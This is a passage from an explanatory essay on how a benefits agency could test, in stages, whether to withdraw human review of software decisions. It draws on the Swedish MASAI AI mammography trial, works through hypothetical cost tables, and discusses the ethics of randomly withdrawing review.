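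Stages can also weaken the incentive to bluff. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extended the threshold to evidence that builds up over time. They use a score that rises as the results favour the applicant. An unsafe system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and a 1 in 60 chance of ever reaching 60, however often anyone looks. The regulator can attach a reward to each score, as long as the rewards multiplied by these chances add up to no more than the applicant's cost. For the vendor that pays $250,000 and hopes to gain $10 million, the agency could set these milestones:

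| Share of claims without review | Extra gain to the vendor | Score required | Most an unsafe system can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $1 million | 20 | $50,000 |
| 50 percent | $3 million | 30 | $100,000 |
| 95 percent | $6 million | 60 | $100,000 |

Little money depends on the smallest step, so it can start on the weakest evidence. The model assumes that the applicant keeps each reward permanently, but an agency that can restore review would take back some of the gain, which makes bluffing even less attractive.

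Restoring human review requires a trigger that leaves no room for dispute and enough staff to act on it. Ending review for most claims would remove the work of dozens of people. If the agency dismisses them all in the first month, it will have too few people to resume review when the trigger goes off. It could instead move them to other work for the first year, though this would delay part of the saving. Caseworkers, by contrast, would be tempted to overturn more decisions in the remaining sample to set off the trigger. To discourage this, blind graders would count caseworkers' wrong reversals against them.

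### The agency's decision

The agency registers its rule in advance and applies it separately to proposed refusals and proposed approvals. If the whole 95 percent range for the benefit of review is below $5 a claim, and hardship payments have not clearly risen in the group without review, the agency starts to withdraw review. If the whole range is above $5, the agency keeps review. If the range includes $5, the agency keeps review while it collects more cases. This default puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove review, much as Ben Green would, but the panel could have chosen a different default.

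Suppose the graders find the following among the 50,000 reviewed claims. The other 360 changes made no material difference.

| | Proposed refusals | Proposed approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| Errors that caseworkers corrected | 80 | 70 |
| Correct proposals that caseworkers made wrong | 25 | 65 |
| Net errors prevented | 55 | 5 |
| Benefit of review per claim | $13.75 | $0.24 |
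| 95 percent range | $8.70 to $18.80 | −$0.90 to $1.30 |

If the agency had pooled all the claims, it would have found an average benefit of $2.40 per claim and ended all review. Analyzing refusals and approvals separately shows that checking refusals is worth much more than it costs, while checking approvals does almost nothing. The agency had to register this split in advance, because if it had searched through twenty types of claim afterwards, a few would have looked good or bad by luck.

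The results on seeded errors also help the union. Ordinary caseworkers catch 15 percent of these errors, and those given half an hour catch 25 percent. Based on the unchanged claims, about 6.7 percent of proposed refusals appear to contain a harmful error. If the catch rates apply to refusals, the longer review would prevent about $13 more harm per refusal and cost $10 more in staff time. The estimate of additional harm prevented ranges from about $6 to $21, so the agency should test longer reviews of refusals before paying for them everywhere.

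| Cost of the assessment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Panel of claimants, caseworkers and officials | $80,000 |
| Statistician, registration, lottery and publication | $230,000 |
| Blind grading of 6,000 claims | $250,000 |
| 800 seeded errors | $40,000 |
| Half-hour reviews of 10,000 claims | $100,000 |
| Total | $700,000 |

The agency also saves $250,000 by not reviewing half the claims in the lottery, and the vendor's fee covers another $250,000. Once caseworkers check only 5 percent of approvals, the agency will save about $4 million a year.

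The remaining sample contains about 10,500 approvals each quarter. At the rate in the study, caseworkers would prevent a net one or two errors in it. The agency sets its trigger at 15. If nothing has changed, the trigger has about a 1 percent chance of going off in a given quarter. If the software gets bad enough for review to be worth its cost again, that chance rises to about 94 percent in the first full quarter. Full restoration would take about 83 full-time caseworkers, so the agency would have to budget for them.

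### Sweden's breast screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden followed many of these steps. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and MASAI tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' reading workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

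*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes several good safeguards. The image archive automatically assigned each examination to a study group after staff had taken the images. The team excluded nobody who was eligible for screening and published its protocol and analysis plan. When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, those women received standard reading, but the team still counted them in the AI group. Tissue samples and a cancer registry supplied the reference standard, so it did not depend on the radiologists' opinion. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and government research funds paid for the study, and the software's maker is not among the listed funders.

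| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44.2 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The plan allowed a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, and the result passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. That margin amounted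 to roughly 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women.

This is strong evidence for that combination of software and radiologists, but not for letting software read mammograms alone, even in programmes that already use one radiologist per image, because a radiologist was meant to read every examination. It also can't show that one radiologist without AI is as good as two, because the AI group had both fewer readings and help from the software.

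Screening found 76 extra cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. We cannot tell from the trial's published results how many belong to each group, although many of the extra tumours were invasive and the least aggressive early growths did not increase.

Sixteen radiologists read the examinations and knew which group each one belonged to. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they kept practising without AI. Wang and Baiocchi's reasoning about habituation suggests that radiologists who always had AI might come to rely on it more. Swedish regions that adopt the method should therefore keep measuring interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many regions had already begun to adopt it when the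 final results came out.

### Models that change faster than the study

The MASAI trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to reporting the main result, and by then its software had a successor. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, against 45.0 percent for the old version. An update can clearly improve results for one kind of case and not for another, so an agency shouldn't assume that a newer model is better at everything its reviewers are there to catch.

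Much of the delay came from waiting two years for interval cancers to appear. The benefits agency handles about 19,000 claims a week and could fill both groups in just over five weeks, but the agency takes six months so it can see whether caseworkers' behaviour changes. An interim check can also provide an early warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's interim check, on its first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

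After an update, the agency can run the new version on the 6,000 graded claims in a day instead of starting again. Graders need to recheck a claim only if the new answer raises a doubt about the old grade. The vendor must never receive those claims, because it could tune the software to them. The test doesn't measure how caseworkers will respond to the new version, so after a major update the agency also goes back one stage until it has another three months of sampled claims.

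A vendor that makes major changes every month would then never get far beyond the first stage. That limit seems right for decisions that can cost a family its income, and the vendor can avoid it by keeping one version stable for longer. Chugg and colleagues' method also gathers evidence about a product that stays the same. The objection still holds for some systems. A small agency with 20,000 claims a year would need five years to fill the two groups, so it would have to pool its cases with other agencies. No study of this size can rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a million cases.

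### Whether withdrawing review at random is ethical

The lottery leaves some people without a check that might have prevented a wrongful refusal. Before the study, the agency might reasonably have guessed that caseworkers catch 30 percent of errors. If that guess were right, withdrawing review from 50,000 claims would let through about 300 errors that caseworkers would have caught.

If the agency would otherwise end review for everyone, the lottery is much safer, because it removes review from 50,000 claims instead of a million and lets the agency measure the damage. But if the agency would have kept all its caseworkers, the study creates a new risk, and claimants are entitled to ask what they get in return.

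The agency can reduce the risk by starting with a few thousand claims and setting a stopping rule for serious harm. After it has measured the outcomes, caseworkers can check all of the about 8,000 refusals sent without review, and the agency can pay anyone it wrongly refused. The checks would cost about $40,000, less than a fifth of what the agency saved by not reviewing those 50,000 claims. But late payment is a poor remedy for someone who has already lost a home, so the agency should leave people in urgent need out of the lottery.

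Consent is harder for a benefits agency than for a hospital. MASAI's organisers told women about the trial in their invitation letters and let them opt out. Only 172 of about 106,000 did, and the Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Claimants should have the same right to ask for ordinary review. They may worry that asking will count against them, though, and if many opt out, the results will apply less reliably to claimants in general.

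For some decisions, withdrawing review would be wrong or illegal. The agency can still compare stored proposals with caseworkers' final decisions, because this leaves review in place for every case. It can also randomise only who sees the software's advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. These methods could miss harms that appear only when people know that nobody is checking, but the agency would still learn most of what it needs to know.

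Where software already acts alone, an agency can add human review to a random sample of cases. In MiDAS's first month, Michigan could have had reviewers carefully check 200 randomly chosen fraud accusations. If the error rate had been close to 47.5 percent, the lower of the two figures from the state's later reviews, the reviewers would have found about 95 false accusations before the system had made tens of thousands.
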